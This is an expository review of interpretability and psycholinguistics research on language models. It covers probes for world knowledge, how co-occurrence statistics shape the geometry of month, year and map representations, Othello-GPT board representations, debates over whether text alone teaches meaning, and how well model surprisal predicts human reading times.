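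Amplifying the identified components improved accuracy on acceptability tests, including BLiMP. This is direct evidence that these components contribute to the model's grammatical choices. Agarwal and colleagues had found no relationship between probe scores and accuracy on filler-gap sentences, so comparing tree probes across models can miss a mechanism that an intervention within one model detects.

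## Calendars, maps and categories derived from word co-occurrence

Linear probes can recover facts about the world, as well as grammar, from language models. In *Language Models Represent Space and Time* (2024), Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark used the names of 39,585 places to train and test a probe that predicts a place's latitude and longitude from Llama-2's representation of the last token of its name. On places the probe hadn't seen, it explained 88 to 91% of the variation in the coordinates. A similar probe for the year a historical figure died explained 79 to 84%. Other researchers found that models' representations of the months form a circle and those of historical years lie along a curve.

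Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than "superficial statistics", and called what the probes found "the basic ingredients of a world model". In *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations* (February 2026), Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues derived the circle, the curve and the map from co-occurrence counts. Even a model pre-trained on shuffled sentences could learn these counts.

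### From counts to a circle

Let Pᵢⱼ be the probability that a pair of nearby words consists of words i and j, and let Pᵢ and Pⱼ be their overall frequencies. If the words were unrelated, Pᵢⱼ would equal PᵢPⱼ. The normalised co-occurrence matrix M measures the departure from this:

Mᵢⱼ = (Pᵢⱼ − PᵢPⱼ) ÷ ½(Pᵢⱼ + PᵢPⱼ)

An entry of M is 0 if two words co-occur as often as chance predicts, positive if more often, and always between −2 and 2. Karkada and colleagues computed M from 2.7 billion words of English Wikipedia, counting pairs up to 16 words apart and giving more weight to closer ones. The entry for a pair of months depends almost entirely on the interval between them, so January and February have about the same value as June and July. The value falls roughly exponentially as the interval grows, and December counts as next to January.

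Programs such as word2vec learn word vectors whose dot products approximate M, so the shape the vectors form follows from the matrix. A simplified calendar with invented values shows how:

| Months apart | Co-occurrence relative to chance | M |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1.86 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 1.50 | 0.4 |
| 2 | 1.22 | 0.2 |
| 3 | 1.00 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.82 | −0.2 |
| 5 | 0.67 | −0.4 |
| 6 | 0.54 | −0.6 |

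In the resulting 12-by-12 matrix, each row is the row above it shifted by one place. The word vectors come from the matrix's eigenvectors, which are lists of numbers that the matrix only rescales. One eigenvector is a wave with one cycle a year, whose value for month t is cos(30° × t), where January is month 0. January therefore gets 1, February 0.87, March 0.5 and April 0.

Multiplying by the matrix replaces each month's value with a weighted sum of all twelve. The month k places later and the month k places earlier have the same weight, and trigonometry gives

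cos(30°(t + k)) + cos(30°(t − k)) = 2 cos(30°k) × cos(30°t)

Each such pair therefore contributes month t's own value times a number that is the same for every month. The whole wave comes back multiplied by its eigenvalue:

λ = 0.6 + 2 × (0.4 × 0.87 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0 + 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.4 × 0.87) + 0.6 ≈ 2.99

The sine wave works the same way and has the same eigenvalue. Each eigenvector supplies one coordinate of the word vectors, scaled by the square root of its eigenvalue, which gives month t the coordinates

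(0.71 × cos 30°t, 0.71 × sin 30°t)

These points lie on a circle, with January at (0.71, 0), April at (0, 0.71) and July at (−0.71, 0). The dot product of the January and February points is 0.43, close to the 0.4 in the table.

Faster waves are also eigenvectors, but their eigenvalues are much smaller: 0.40 for three cycles a year, 0.21 for five and 0 for the rest. The circle accounts for 83% of the total. Slow waves dominate because co-occurrence changes gradually from one month to the next, as it also does with the exponential decay in real text.

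Years don't wrap around, so their two slowest waves trace an open curve instead of a circle, and the faster waves add ripples to it. A linear probe can still read the year, because a weighted sum of waves can approximate a straight line. Karkada and colleagues prove that, in an idealised case, the squared error of a probe using r directions falls at least as fast as 1/r for dates and 1/√r for positions on a map. Halving these bounds takes about twice as many directions for dates and four times as many for maps.

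### The match with a language model

Karkada and colleagues compared these predictions with Gemma 2 2B, using prompts such as "The month of the year is January". Its representations of months formed a circle and its representations of years formed an open curve, both as predicted. For 48 US states, the researchers assumed that co-occurrence depends only on distance, and so predicted directions that vary slowly across the map. Gemma had similar directions, apart from one that separated one-token names from two-token names.

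The derivation applies to fixed word vectors, but a transformer can adjust a word's representation to its context. "May" is also a verb, which pulls its word vector out of the circle of months. Gemma's representation of "May" was also off the circle when the word was given alone, but after "The month of the year is" it moved towards its proper place over successive layers.

The months still form a circle in the right order when the word vectors are computed without data on how often months occur together, as they do in date ranges and lists. Karkada and colleagues tested this by setting all 144 month–month entries of M to 0, the chance level, and computing new word vectors with 1,000 dimensions. Their abstract describes the test as removing every sentence in which two months occur, but in the experiment they edited the counts and not the text.

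They explain the result with a latent variable, a quantity that the text never has to mention but that affects which words appear in it. Here it is the time of year. Suppose a word i is most common at time tᵢ, and its probability at time t is

P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

where g is highest at zero and falls off on both sides. Averaged over the year, the co-occurrence of any two such words depends only on the interval between their peaks. "December" and "January" both occur near "ski", and "August" near "beach", so the seasonal words put the months in order even when all direct evidence about pairs of months is gone. Ten strongly seasonal words were enough to restore the circle, while the number words from "one" to "seventeen" were not.

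The circle also remains because the vectors have only 1,000 dimensions, so they keep only patterns that run through much of the vocabulary. Editing 144 of 625 million entries hardly affects those patterns. With as many dimensions as words, the vectors could reproduce the edited entries exactly, and the circle would disappear. Nobody retrained a transformer for this test, so it is only indirect evidence about language models.

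### Categories

*Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence* (Nava and Wyart, May 2026) extends the approach to categories such as organism, animal and bird. It takes the categories from WordNet, a database of word meanings, and finds that two words co-occur less the more steps separate them in WordNet's hierarchy.

Take just four words, "flower", "tree", "bird" and "fish", with invented values for M of 1 for a word with itself, 0.4 within plants or within animals, and 0.1 between a plant and an animal. These are the eigenvectors:

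| What the direction separates | Flower | Tree | Bird | Fish | Eigenvalue |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 + 0.4 + 2 × 0.1 = 1.6 |
| Plants from animals | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | 1 + 0.4 − 2 × 0.1 = 1.2 |
| Flower from tree | 1 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |
| Bird from fish | 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | 1 − 0.4 = 0.6 |

The broad division has a larger eigenvalue than the narrow ones when "flower" occurs with "tree" more often than with "bird". Nava and Wyart prove that this coarse-to-fine order holds for larger hierarchies with two branches at each step if co-occurrence is above chance and falls with distance.

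Nava and Wyart found the predicted pattern in word2vec vectors and in Gemma 2B's unembeddings, the vectors it uses to score each possible next token. Park and colleagues had earlier explained such geometry by its usefulness, since separate directions would let a model change a concept from bird to fish without making it any less an animal. Nava and Wyart show that the geometry can arise without that benefit. But Gemma has only one unembedding per token, whatever the context, so they tested the part of the transformer that most resembles a set of word vectors.

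### Co-occurrence and attention

A transformer doesn't compute M. It moves information between words by attention, so the question is why co-occurrence should shape its representations at all. Adler, Byers and Crovella (2026), in *Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation*, measured how much attention each token pays to each other token on average over a large body of text. They call this average the attention mean field. If a word can occur at most once in a context, it is

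average attention from s to t = P(t is in the context of s) × attention paid to t when it is there

If "cold" appears before "October" in 2% of contexts and receives 5% of a head's attention when it does, its average attention across all contexts is 0.1%. Doubling the co-occurrence would double that average. Adler and colleagues report a strong correlation between average attention and co-occurrence, which helps explain why the geometry derived from counts appears in real models.

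They then replaced the attention in every head with its average and predicted the mean representation of the 1,000 most frequent tokens at each layer. The scores below are cosine similarities with the true means, where 1 means the same direction. The last row comes from running the model on each token alone.

| Source of the attention weights | GPT-2 | Gemma 2 2B |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Average attention | 0.907 | 0.830 |
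| Co-occurrence counts | 0.834 | 0.724 |
| No surrounding words | 0.797 | 0.686 |

Adler and colleagues conclude that co-occurrence reproduces much of the effect of average attention. That seems generous, since most of the score can be reached without using any surrounding words. Average attention raises the score further, but co-occurrence reproduces only about a third of that gain in GPT-2 and a quarter in Gemma. In a larger model, Qwen-3-14B, a numerical instability made co-occurrence do much worse than using no surrounding words.

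Averages describe a model much better early in training than after it. In Pythia models with 160 million to 12 billion parameters, Adler and colleagues replaced the attention of frequent tokens with a prediction that used the averages and the words present, but not their order. For roughly the first 100 training steps, while the loss was falling steeply, the replacement didn't affect it. The losses with and without the replacement then diverged as induction heads formed. In the fully trained GPT-2, the replacement raised the loss on ordinary text by 2.36, which multiplies perplexity by about ten. A derivation from word pairs can therefore explain the average position of "October" among the months, but it misses much of what a trained model computes about a particular passage.

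### Statistics or structure?

If word counts are enough to produce a map, a successful probe isn't evidence that a model encodes more than word counts. Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, tested this on Gurnee and Tegmark's places and historical figures, comparing language models with two kinds of fixed vector. One is the average of the ordinary vectors for the words in a name. The other is an "entity vector", learned for a single Wikipedia article, so Paris in Texas and Paris in France have different vectors. The table covers the items that have an entity vector.

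| Representation | Latitude / longitude explained (%) | Median error (km) | Year of death explained (%) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Averaged word vectors (GloVe) | 48 / 55 | 3,480 | 54 |
| Entity vectors | 79 / 79 | 2,448 | 80 |
| Pythia 2.8B | 77 / 81 | 1,192 | 74 |
| Llama-2 7B | 89 / 90 | 758 | 82 |

Predictions can explain most of the variation in latitude with little information about where places are within their countries. Guessing the average position of each place's country explains 96% of it. Within countries, Llama-2's predictions correlate with true latitude at only 0.36, though that is better than the 0.25 for entity vectors. Barenholtz argues that the models do better mostly by putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations could also achieve.

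Barenholtz describes the entity vectors as matching Pythia on coordinates, but Pythia's typical error is half as large. The share of variance explained depends on squared errors, so placing a few locations on the wrong continent can obscure much greater precision elsewhere. The entity vectors also have an advantage because each is already linked to a specific place, while a transformer must infer which place a name refers to.

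When Barenholtz left a whole continent out of the training data, probes on every representation predicted that continent's coordinates worse than a constant guess. This gives reason to doubt that the probes read a general coordinate system. It is weaker evidence against a map in the model, because Karkada and colleagues describe the map as a curved sheet. A linear probe fitted to one part of a curved sheet will usually predict another part poorly, even if the places are in the right order.

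A representation derived from word counts can still contain accurate information about the world. "December" occurs near "January" more often than near "July" because people write about events that are close in time and about the weather that goes with them. The counts therefore reflect the order of the months, and a model that learns the counts learns that order too. Karkada and colleagues describe such geometry as a form of perceptual grounding, citing models that arrange colours in a wheel without visual input. On this reading, Gurnee and Tegmark pose a false choice between superficial statistics and representations of the real world.

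This seems right about the origin of the information, but the representations also reflect writers' habits. Wikipedia covers the two world wars so heavily that the curve of years has kinks at both. Barenholtz found that the names of eastern places lie closer to British spellings such as "learnt", and those of western places to words like "Purdue", an American university. A probe can use such associations to place a town correctly even if nothing in the model represents distance. *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language Model Embeddings* (2026) reports a signal for time in two commercial text-embedding models and interprets it as information about the real world, but names changes in grammar as a possible alternative explanation. If old titles are worded differently from new ones, a model could date them by their style.

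Showing that the model calculates with the structure would be better evidence of a world model. A circle suits questions like "What is five months after November?" If January is at 0° and each month is 30° further on, November is at 300°. Adding five months (150°) gives 450°, which is the same as 90°, or April. According to Adler and colleagues, Engels and colleagues (2025) found causal evidence that models use their circles of days and months. Karkada and colleagues cite other work in which models use Fourier structure (combinations of waves) for addition and a curved representation to decide where to break a line of text.

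Even if a model represents the months in a circle, it may not do calendar arithmetic by moving around that circle. *Arithmetic in the Wild: Llama Uses Base-10 Addition to Reason about Cyclic Concepts* (Feucht et al., 2026) describes another method. To find the month five months after November, the model would add 11 and 5 to get 16, then convert 16 to April. Both methods compute an answer from the month and the number in the question, which a fixed set of word vectors does not do by itself.

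For maps, Barenholtz proposes testing places whose described location differs from what their names and usual associations suggest. For example, a story might put a town called Marseille on the coast of Norway. The word vector for "Marseille" would stay the same, so a probe could recover the new location only if the model had used the text to update its representation of the town. The model would also have to update its representation to follow a situation that changes during a story.

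## Probing for roles, reference and truth in sentences

"Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary" contain the same words, but their order shows who pushed whom. In *What do you learn from context?*, Tenney, Xia and colleagues (2019) used edge probing to measure how much of this kind of information a probe can recover.

An edge is a labelled link between two stretches of a sentence. For example, the researchers mark "pushed" and "Mary", and the probe must predict that Mary is the pusher. It receives only the vectors of the marked words, so any information it uses about the rest of the sentence must come from those vectors. In the coreference task, the probe predicts whether two expressions, such as "Disney" and "it", refer to the same thing.

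As a baseline, Tenney and colleagues trained the same probe on each model's context-free word vectors. The scores below are F1 scores, which combine the share of true labels the probe finds with the share of its predictions that are correct.

| Task | ELMo, no context | ELMo | BERT-large, no context | BERT-large |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Grammatical relation between two words | 80.4 | 93.9 | 80.2 | 95.4 |
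| Core roles (who pushed whom) | 73.6 | 92.6 | 76.3 | 94.6 |
| Other roles (purpose, cause) | 75.4 | 84.1 | 76.9 | 86.9 |
| Properties of a participant (was the pusher aware of it?) | 80.1 | 84.8 | 79.6 | 85.8 |
| Coreference | 75.3 | 84.0 | 75.7 | 91.4 |
| Coreference, hard cases | 54.3 | 53.5 | 53.0 | 61.4 |

Tenney and colleagues concluded that context adds more information about syntax than about meaning. Core semantic roles gain a lot from context, but they follow syntax closely, since the subject of "pushed" is normally the pusher. The conclusion fits ELMo better than BERT-large, which gains about as much on ordinary coreference (16 points) as on grammatical relations (15 points). Harder coreference cases include "Characters entertain audiences because they want people to be happy", where syntax doesn't determine who "they" are. BERT-large's lead on these cases is uncertain because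 its score varied by about 6 points either way.

Much of the benefit of context comes from neighbouring words. When the probe could combine the context-free vectors of a word and the two words on either side of it, it closed 79% of the gap between the baseline and ELMo. It closed less of the gap on coreference and non-core roles, so ELMo's smaller gains on these semantic tasks depended more on distant words.

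### Structure and meaning in a larger model

These results come from 2018 models. In *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026) studied the 671-billion-parameter model DeepSeek-V3 and separated syntax from meaning by averaging sentence vectors. For "We must carefully observe the rules", they averaged the vectors of other sentences with the same sequence of parts of speech, such as "We can barely see the stars". The meanings of these sentences differ, so the average mostly keeps their shared structure. Averaging the vectors of the original sentence's translations into six languages gives a vector for its meaning.

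They then removed the direction of one average from the sentence's vector. One test measured whether a linear probe could identify the sentence's part-of-speech sequence, and the other measured whether its paraphrase's vector was among the three most similar. The table gives the best layer's score.

| Deleted from the vector | Part-of-speech sequence (%) | Paraphrase found (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
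| Nothing | 85 | 85 |
| Meaning | 85 | 66 |
| Structure | 10 | 90 |
| Meaning of an unrelated sentence | 85 | 83 |
| Structure of an unrelated sentence | 81 | 85 |

Information about structure and meaning is therefore partly separable. On another measure, which compares sentences' nearest neighbours, deleting structural information made paraphrases less alike, while deleting information about meaning hardly affected the similarity of sentences with the same structure. Acevedo and colleagues take this asymmetry as a sign that syntax is more independent than meaning. But deleting structural information slightly improved the search for paraphrases, so the asymmetry depends on the measure.

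"Meaning" in this experiment may also be little more than topic. A vector that recorded only that a sentence was about obeying rules could match "The rules must be followed with care". To show that the vectors encode roles, the test would need pairs like "Mary pushed John" and "John pushed Mary". The sentences had at most ten words, and the researchers didn't test how the deletions affect the text DeepSeek-V3 writes.

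### Beakers that fill and empty

A text can also imply facts that no sentence in it states. Take this one:

- The first beaker has 2 green, the second beaker has 3 red. Drain 2 from the first beaker.

The first beaker is now empty, so the next instruction can't be to pour from it. If the beaker had started with 4 units, the next instruction could be to pour from it. The last sentence is the same in both cases, so an n-gram model given only that sentence makes the same prediction for both. Using longer sequences seldom helps, because most of them never appear in the training text and so have no counts.

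Li, Nye and Andreas (2021), in *Implicit Representations of Meaning in Neural Language Models*, tested whether BART and T5 track how instructions in a text change the contents of beakers. Both are transformers with an encoder that reads the whole text and a decoder that writes a continuation. The researchers fine-tuned the models to predict the next instruction, then trained a linear probe to predict each beaker's final contents from the encoder's vectors for the words that describe its initial contents. These vectors can reflect later events because the encoder processes each word using the words both before and after it.

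The probe got 75.5% of beakers right with T5, compared with 62.7% for assuming that nothing had changed and 64.9% for the best untrained network. In a text adventure game with doors, keys and chests, the probe was right for 96.9% of objects and pairs of objects, compared with 81.8% for always guessing the most common state.

Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, proposes a way to put such scores on a common scale. The floor is what simple inputs already predict, the ceiling is what the full input can predict, and the result is the share of the distance between them that the probe covers:

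(probe score − floor) ÷ (ceiling − floor)

The instructions fully determine the beakers' contents, so the ceiling is 100%. With "nothing changed" as the floor, the probe gains 12.8 of the 37.3 points between floor and ceiling, or 34%. The same calculation for the game, with the most common state as the floor, gives 83%. The probe therefore recovered only about a third of the available information about the beakers from T5's representations. Most of this came from pre-training on ordinary text, since T5 scored 74.1% without fine-tuning on beakers, while a network with fine-tuning but no pre-training scored 62.8%.

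To find out whether the models use this information, Li, Nye and Andreas wrote two texts with the same starting contents, one about emptying the first beaker and the other about emptying the second. They took the encoder's vectors for the first text and replaced those describing the second beaker with the ones from the second text. The combined vectors don't correspond to any real text, but they should represent both beakers as empty. With the unedited vectors, 29 to 38% of T5's continuations made sense for two empty beakers, compared with 75% after the edit. For BART, the share rose from between 16 and 20% to 58%.

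The edited vectors clearly affect what the model writes, but they may not represent emptiness. They might only record that an instruction has drained this beaker, after which the training texts seldom mention it. Copying vectors from a text whose instructions drain only half the beaker would help separate the two explanations. *Language Models as Agent Models* (2022) counts the result as evidence that models represent the state of objects, but allows that a purely syntactic model might yet explain the predictions.

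### Othello-GPT

Board games make this kind of question easier to study because the rules determine the correct state exactly. In Othello, two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8 × 8 board. A move is legal only if it traps a line of the opponent's discs between the new disc and another of the player's own. The trapped discs then change colour.

In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained an eight-layer GPT model, Othello-GPT, on 20 million Othello games made up of random legal moves. Each game was a list of squares, such as C5 or D6, and the model never saw the rules or the board. On new games, its top prediction was illegal only 0.01% of the time, against 93% for an untrained network. Memorised games can't explain this, because the error rate was still only 0.02% when the researchers removed from the training data every game that began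 with a particular one of the four possible opening moves.

Counts of recent moves can't explain it either. *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) points out that a move's legality depends on the discs across the whole board. Suppose an empty square is next to a white disc, with a black disc just beyond it in the same line. Black can play on the empty square and trap the white disc. If a much earlier move had turned the black disc white, the same play might be illegal, even if the last ten moves were identical. Knowing which squares the players have used isn't enough, because the colours depend on the order of play.

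Li, Hopkins and colleagues trained probes to identify each square as black, white or empty. Linear probes were wrong on at least 20% of squares, while small neural networks were wrong on only 1.7% in the best layer. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, then found that linear probes reach up to 99.6% accuracy if the labels are "mine", "yours" and "empty" from the point of view of the player about to move. Always choosing the most common colour for each square at that stage of the game gives 61.8%. The earlier linear probes did worse because "mine" means black on one turn and white on the next, and a fixed weighted sum can't reverse its answer every turn.

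Both teams also edited the model's representation of the board. Nanda and colleagues added the "mine" direction for one square to the model's vectors, which should make the model treat an opponent's disc there as the player's own. They compared its top predictions with the legal moves on the altered board, counting illegal predictions and missed legal moves as errors. The average number of errors fell from 2.7 without the edit to 0.10 with it. In the earlier study, edits worked even for boards that no legal game could produce. These results are much better evidence than probe accuracy alone that Othello-GPT uses its representation of the board to choose moves.

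### How good is the model's board?

Later work has extended and challenged this result. *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis* (2025) reports that seven language models trained on the game also learned the board, with up to 99% accuracy in a test that needs no labelled boards.

Nanda and colleagues found that late in a game, Othello-GPT often computes the right legal moves in an earlier layer than the one where probes can decode the whole board. Simpler rules may be enough to find legal moves when few squares are empty. Editing the model's internal representation of the board still worked in late positions, with an average of 0.11 errors, so the model probably combines several methods.

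In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) tested whether a transformer that has learned Othello moves relies on the board when it learns a new task. They gave each board an arbitrary label of 0 or 1, fine-tuned the model on a small sample, and checked its labels for other games. If it relied on the board, it should give the same label to two games that reached the same position in different ways. The pre-trained transformer scored 0.70 out of 1 on this, the same as one without pre-training. Pre-training made the model worse at giving different boards different labels (0.62, against 0.84 without it). The pre-trained model was especially likely to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves.

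These results are consistent with the editing experiments, which tested the model on the task it was trained for. They show that a model can use a representation to predict the next move without using it as a general basis for learning about the game.

Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, offer an explanation of why the board is incomplete. Some squares have no effect on which moves are legal next, so predicting the next move gives the model no direct reason to represent them. Two indirect influences remain:

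- **Later predictions.** Attention at later positions can retrieve the information, so errors there also affect what the model stores now.
- **Shared weights.** The same weights process every position, so a feature that helps at one move also appears at others.

Rofin and colleagues retrained the model and measured how much each influence contributed to its representation of each square. The total was between 12 and 19 on their scale for squares that mattered to the next move, and between 4 and 10 for the others. Probes were also less accurate on the squares that didn't matter to the next move. The same reasoning could explain why a language model keeps track of a beaker that the text won't mention again for several sentences.

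*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model via Adversarial Sequences* (2026) found only a weak causal link between board probes and predicted moves in board-game models. The changes to a representation that most affected the probe were almost unrelated to those that most affected the predicted move. However, the probe used the same vectors that the model turns directly into a prediction, and the model may already have used the board information by that point. Nanda and colleagues, by contrast, edited every layer.

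### Can text alone teach meaning?

In 2020 Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued that no system trained only on text can learn what the text means. They reasoned that meaning links expressions to something outside language, such as objects or a speaker's intentions, and that text alone contains no evidence about this link. They compared such a system to one trained on all the Java code on GitHub, with no record of what the code does when it runs.

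*Transparency Helps Reveal When Language Models Learn Meaning* (Wu, Merrill and colleagues, 2022) examines an exception that Bender and Koller had allowed. Some code comes with unit tests, which state the output expected for a given input, and these could supply weak evidence about meaning. Merrill and others had already proved that such statements of equality are enough for learning which expressions are equivalent, if every expression means the same thing in all contexts. Wu and colleagues call a language that meets this condition strongly transparent.

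The test used two artificial logics whose formulas combine T (true) and F (false) using "and", "or" and "not". The training text consisted of equations such as "(T and F) = (F or F)". In the second logic, "(not T)" also reverses the meaning of T in the part of the formula it is joined to. The formula "((not T) or (T and T))" is therefore true in the first logic and false in the second.

After pre-training, probes predicted whether two new formulas had the same value. In a test without a probe, the model completed an equation with T or F. The table gives accuracy in percent, and guessing would score 50.

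| Test | Next-token model, fixed meanings | Next-token model, shifting meanings | Masked model, fixed meanings | Masked model, shifting meanings |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Simple probe | 98.8 | 79.9 | 50.1 | 49.5 |
| Probe with attention | 100.0 | 82.5 | 63.8 | 49.7 |
| No probe | 97.0 | 91.1 | 95.4 | 50.4 |

Trained only on text, the next-token model learned to evaluate formulas it had never seen. But when the training data left out trivial equations such as "a = a", the simple probe's accuracy fell to chance.

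This challenges Bender and Koller's second premise, because text that shows which expressions are equal does contain evidence about meaning. It does not refute their first premise. If T and F swapped meanings, and "and" and "or" did too, every equation in the training text would still be correct, so the model could not learn from the text which symbol stands for truth. It did learn how expressions relate to each other, and whether that counts as learning meaning depends partly on how meaning is defined. Bender and Koller also predicted that no pure language model could complete "Three plus five equals". Larger models soon did such sums easily, but arithmetic can also be learned as a set of relations between expressions.

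In natural language, meanings shift with context. "He speaks Lao" and "He speaks the official language of Laos" are true in the same circumstances. "She wants to meet Yuri Gagarin" and "She wants to meet the first person in space" may not be, because she might not know they are the same man. Wu and colleagues trained probes on GPT-2 and BERT to distinguish these two kinds of pair. The probes scored 100% on simple sentences, where detecting a verb like "wants" is enough. When each sentence joined a clause of each kind, so that the verbs alone could not distinguish the pairs, accuracy fell to 50 or 51%. This is weak evidence about language models in general, since both models are now old and the probe had to find the relevant clause from a single vector per sentence.

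Ordinary text may contain indirect evidence about entailment. One sentence entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. For example, "Mary owns a poodle" entails "Mary owns a dog". William Merrill and others proved in 2022 that a perfect next-word predictor's probabilities would reveal entailment if writers avoided redundancy. A writer who has mentioned the poodle has no reason to add that Mary owns a dog, so the second sentence should be about as unlikely there as an outright repetition.

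Merrill and colleagues tried a similar test on real language models in *Can You Learn Semantics Through Next-Word Prediction?* (2024). The test identified entailment well above chance on many sets of sentence pairs, but entailed sentences tended to be more probable, whereas the theory predicted they would be less probable. The researchers attribute this to people repeating themselves more than the theory assumed, for instance when they explain something. The probabilities therefore contain information about entailment, but the proof's assumption about writers is wrong. We would also expect the reversed result if sentences on the same topic simply raise each other's probability, so above-chance accuracy alone can't show that the models represent entailment.

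## Predicting how long people take to read a word

People read a word faster when it is predictable, so researchers also test language models by using their probabilities to predict reading times. They measure these times in two main ways. In self-paced reading, a participant presses a key to reveal each word, and a computer records the time between presses. In eye-tracking, a camera follows the reader's eyes. The eyes rest on one word (a fixation), jump to another and sometimes go back, so a word has several reading times.

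| Measure | What it includes |
| --- | --- |
| First fixation duration | The first fixation on the word |
| Gaze duration | All fixations on the word before the eyes first leave it |
| Go-past duration | All the time until the eyes move past the word, including any return to earlier words |
| Total reading time | All fixations on the word, including later returns |

The link between probability and time comes from surprisal theory. John Hale proposed in 2001 that a word is harder to process the higher its surprisal, and took the probabilities from an explicit grammar. Roger Levy developed the theory in 2008. In its usual form today, the relationship is a straight line:

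reading time = a + b × surprisal

If a were 200 ms and b were 4 ms per bit, a word with a probability of 1/2 would take 204 ms and a word with a probability of 1/1,024 would take 240 ms. Each halving of the probability adds 4 ms. *The Effect of Surprisal on Reading Times in Information Seeking* (Gruteke Klein, Meiri and colleagues, 2024) tested this linear relationship on the eye movements of 360 English speakers reading Guardian articles. In ordinary reading, a flexible curve predicted gaze durations no better than a straight line. Most earlier studies agree, though a few found that reading time rises faster at high surprisals.

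### The gain from adding surprisal

Long words and rare words take longer to read, and they also tend to have high surprisal. To find out what surprisal adds, researchers fit two regressions to the same reading times. The baseline uses simple properties, typically word length and frequency, and the other regression uses these properties plus a model's surprisal. Psychometric predictive power is the difference between them:

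ΔLL = log-likelihood with surprisal − log-likelihood without it

The likelihood is how probable the observed times are if the regression's errors follow a bell curve. Suppose someone spends 300 ms on "Tupelo". The baseline predicts 250 ms, the regression with surprisal predicts 280 ms, and both have errors with a standard deviation of 100 ms. The gain for this word is

(50² − 20²) ÷ (2 × 100²) = 0.105

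Average gains are much smaller, because reading times vary a lot for reasons unrelated to the text. If surprisal reduces the standard deviation of the errors from 100 to 99 ms, the average gain is log(100 ÷ 99), or about 0.01 per word. Some studies report this average, while others report the sum over hundreds of thousands of observations, so a ΔLL of 100 in one study may be no larger per word than a ΔLL of 0.01 in another.

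### Better models, then worse ones

Early results suggested that better language models also predict reading times better. Goodkind and Bicknell (2018), in *Predictive power of word surprisal for reading times is a linear function*, compared n-gram models and recurrent networks and found that their power to predict reading times rose steadily as perplexity fell. We would expect this if readers' own predictions are close to the best possible ones.

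Larger transformers reversed the trend. Oh and Schuler (2022), in *Why Does Surprisal From Larger Transformer-Based Language Models Provide a Poorer Fit*, tested 17 models from three families, with 124 million to 66 billion parameters. They used two standard datasets, Natural Stories, which has self-paced reading times from 181 people, and the Dundee corpus, which has the eye movements of 10 people reading newspaper editorials. In every family, the larger the model, the worse it predicted reading times. Gruteke Klein and colleagues later compared 30 models with up to 70 billion parameters on reading data they collected themselves, and the best predictor was a Pythia model with only 70 million.

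The amount of training has a similar effect. *Transformer-Based Language Model Surprisal Predicts Human Reading Times Best* (Oh, 2023) found that most transformers of contemporary size predict reading times best after about two billion training tokens, and then get worse even as their perplexity keeps falling. This is consistent with the early studies. *To model human linguistic prediction, make LLMs less superhuman* (Oh and Linzen, 2025) plotted many models together and found that predictive power first rose with accuracy and then fell. The older models are on the rising part of the curve.

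### Rare words and names

Oh and Schuler found that regressions using larger models' surprisals underestimated reading times for names, nouns and adjectives, and overestimated them for function words such as conjunctions.

Oh, Yue and Schuler (2024), in *Frequency Explains the Inverse Correlation of Large Language Models' Size*, traced much of larger models' disadvantage in predicting reading times to rare words. They tested four model families on four datasets and divided the words in each dataset into five groups by frequency. The disadvantage was greatest in the rarest fifth, where larger models' surprisals were also furthest below those of smaller models. People slow down at a rare name that a large model may have predicted easily.

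A regression fits one slope to all words, so low surprisals for rare words can cause errors elsewhere. Here is an invented example with three words and no other predictors:

| Word | Reading time (ms) | Small model's surprisal (bits) | Predicted time (ms) | Large model's surprisal (bits) | Predicted time (ms) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Function word | 220 | 2 | 220 | 2 | 214 |
| Ordinary noun | 240 | 6 | 240 | 6 | 257 |
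| Rare name | 290 | 16 | 290 | 8 | 279 |

The models' surprisals differ only for the name. The large model gives the name a low surprisal, so the best-fitting slope rises from 5 to about 11 ms per bit. The predicted reading time is still 11 ms too short for the name and is now 17 ms too long for the ordinary noun.

In the Pythia models, this difference develops after training step 1,000, or about two billion tokens. Until then, models of all sizes gave similar surprisals, and learning less common words made them better predictors of reading times. From step 2,000 on, the larger models gave lower surprisals than the smaller ones, especially for rare words, and their errors in predicting reading times for those words grew faster.

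Oh and colleagues then limited the fully trained models to the last 49, 24 or 9 tokens of context. This raised the surprisal of rare words more in larger models, which had evidently relied more on distant text. But larger models also used the nearest words better, so their use of distant text explains only part of their advantage.

### Specialised attention heads

Predictive power might instead peak because of a change inside the network. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* (Aoyama and Wilcox, 2025) connects the peak to a short period of training when two kinds of attention head appear: induction heads, which copy repeated sequences, and heads that attend from a word to the word it depends on in the parse tree.

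In Pythia, these heads appear at about two billion tokens, so either the number of tokens or the appearance of the heads could explain the peak in predictive power equally well. To separate the two, Aoyama and Wilcox trained small GPT-2 models with different batch sizes, which changes how many tokens a model has been trained on when the heads form. In some of these models, the heads appeared after only about 64 million tokens. On three of four reading datasets, predictive power peaked at about the same time as the heads appeared, whatever the number of tokens. This is good evidence that the peak does not depend on reaching two billion tokens. A model with no attention layers also did not decline at the point where models with one or two layers began to get worse.

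However, induction heads may not cause the decline. When Aoyama and Wilcox switched off one head at a time, switching off induction heads seemed to help the smallest Pythia model predict reading times in the Dundee corpus. Across other models and datasets, the results were inconsistent, and no correlation remained significant after correction for the number of tests.

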